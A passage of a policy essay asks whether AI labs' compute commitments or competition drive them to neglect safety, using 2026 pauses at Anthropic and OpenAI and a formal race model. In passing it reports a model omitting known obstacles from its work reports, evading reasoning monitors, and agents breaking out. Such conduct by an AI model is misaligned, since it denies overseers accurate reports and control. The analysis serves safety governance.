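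Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit on the cost of its November delay. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $2.1 billion every six weeks. The delay would have wasted that much only if every machine had stood idle, and Anthropic could use most of them to serve customers or run other experiments. The limit is rising. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the ordered capacity is delivered, which is expected in December. At that rate, six weeks would cost about $4.3 billion.

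Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay, and its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November. This is weak evidence that a pause pleases shareholders, because Anthropic had already told them about a delay in its prospectus, and rumors that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. But it counts against the idea that the stock market makes a safety delay unaffordable.

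Anthropic also had enough cash to pay for six idle weeks, whatever it owes in the 2030s. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October, and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that its share sale raised another $81 billion in November.

### Why these cases are a limited test

The pauses disprove the strongest version of the fourth premise, that a developer with enormous commitments will never stop work for safety. But they were short and covered only part of each company's work. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about the summer pauses, while judging that Anthropic's halt to higher-risk RL was probably the more expensive of its two. (The other was a halt to outside cybersecurity tests.)

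The companies also kept releasing stronger models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the hardest to judge. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the company's safety document, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because of how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 may still report its work much better than GPT-6.1 did, since OpenAI compared it with the earlier GPT-6. But the weaknesses are similar enough that OpenAI may have released GPT-6.2 in November despite a problem that had helped persuade it to hold back GPT-6.1.

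OpenAI had also lost people who might have argued for longer pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August the head of ethics, the head of safety systems and two other senior safety figures had recently left. The article also quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thought the August pause was a good sign. In her view, what matters is whether laboratories give themselves as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard.

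Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that a developer that paused alone might leave the field to less careful rivals. The new policy sets public safety goals that Anthropic describes as "no hard commitments", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic then paused work three or four times in the next ten months. A company can therefore do more or less than it pledged, so the text of Microsoft's doctrine is a poor guide to what the company would do.

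The most important limit is that most of the bills have not arrived. If half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, the company will pay about $106 billion a year on average, six times its rate of spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. A pause in 2029, with slower sales and those bills due, would test the fourth premise much harder than anything that happened in 2026.

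OpenAI's case has a similar weakness. Its reported computing plans grew in the same year it paused work, so the pauses evidently did not reduce the capacity it wanted.

### How a race can start without any spending

Even if these companies are racing, their spending may not be the cause. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that competition alone can push developers into neglecting safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability depends partly on luck, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability after subtracting its precautions wins. The winner's AI either works safely or causes a disaster that hurts everyone, and a disaster is less likely the more precautions the winner took.

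The other factor is enmity, meaning how much a team dislikes losing to a rival that builds its AI safely. A team with zero enmity is as happy for the rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 points. Full precautions use up 100 points and make the AI certainly safe, precautions that use up 80 points make it 80 percent safe, and so on. Building a safe AI is worth 100 to the winner. Enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's when it chooses its precautions.

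If both teams take 80 points of precautions, each wins half the time and has an 80 percent chance of a safe result, so each can expect 40. If one team cuts its precautions to 70, it wins about 59.5 percent of the time and can expect 41.7. Its rival has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until they reach 50. Each can then expect 25, and a team that cut further to 40 would expect only 23.8. If both had taken full precautions, each could have expected 50.

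In general, when the teams do not know anyone's capability, the level of precaution they settle on equals the range of capability divided by the product of the number of teams and enmity, up to a maximum of 100. The range is 100 in every row below.

| Teams | Enmity | Precautions each team takes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 62.5 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 50% |
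| 3 | 1 | 33.3 | 66.7% |

Knowing more about rivals can make a race less safe. If both teams can see that one is 10 points ahead, and enmity is 1, the leader can take only 10 points of precautions without risking defeat, because with any more the other team could win by taking none. The average gap between two such teams is 33 points, so on average the winner takes 33 points of precautions instead of 50. After the summer's incidents, Suleyman called for laboratories to inform third parties, not each other, so this is not a direct objection to his proposal. But it suggests that a company following closely behind the leaders, as MAI aims to, can make them less careful.

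No team in this model has bought a data center or signed a lease. Two companies that rented all their computers by the hour could end up in the same race, so if a heavily invested company neglects safety, that does not show that its investment caused the neglect.

### What capital could add

Armstrong and his co-authors did not include capital in their model, but capital might matter in it because fixed bills make losing worse. A company that rents computing by the hour can shrink if a rival wins, while one that owes $100 billion a year might go bankrupt. That works like an increase in enmity, and in the table, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 takes the chance of disaster from zero to more than a third.

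Capital can also make a race safer. If the cost of computing keeps a third team out, the remaining two take 50 points of precautions instead of 33. And if success depends more on who has the most machines than on who skips the most tests, precautions hurt a team's chances less. In the two-team example, widening the range of capability from 100 points to 150 would raise precautions from 50 to 75. But if both teams buy the same number of machines, neither gains a lead and this benefit disappears.

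Some of what Anthropic has done helps separate the two causes. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. Its leases and chip contracts would cost the same either way, so they cannot easily explain why it would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too. Competition can. (A first trial might be short for practical reasons, and proposing a rule costs less than obeying one.)

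The prospectus supports the same reading. In it, Anthropic warned investors that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Mowshowitz also took it to mean that Anthropic would slow down substantially only if the whole industry did, and that its business would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. A month later, Amodei announced the six-week delay, less than two weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic undertook the delay alone, so competition does not fully decide what it does either.

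Spending commitments probably intensify competitive pressure more than they create a separate pressure. Anthropic would worry less about customers leaving for a better model if it did not owe so much for the machines that serve them. On the 2026 evidence, competition explains more of what the developers did and said than spending does, and an agreement to slow down together would relieve more of the pressure than smaller data-center budgets.

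### How Microsoft differs

Microsoft is under less pressure from both causes than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its existing business is very profitable and mostly does not depend on having the best AI model. It owns part of both companies, so it would also profit from their success. In the model's terms, its enmity is low, which should make it more careful than either of them.

Microsoft could pause more easily than these developers, at least on its own models. If Anthropic can delay its main product for six weeks while owing more than a decade of revenue, Microsoft could delay a model that is supposed to trail the leaders anyway. But it would need a reason, and most of the developers that paused had just seen their own agents break out.

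Microsoft does lack one protection that Anthropic has. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, and whose founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Microsoft is an ordinary company whose executives could lose their jobs if shareholders turned against a costly pause.

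These cases are least informative about Microsoft as a supplier, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused their own training and their cloud providers did not have to refuse them anything. Microsoft's low enmity does not make it more likely to restrain its customers, because it profits whichever one wins and so has little reason to slow any of them down.
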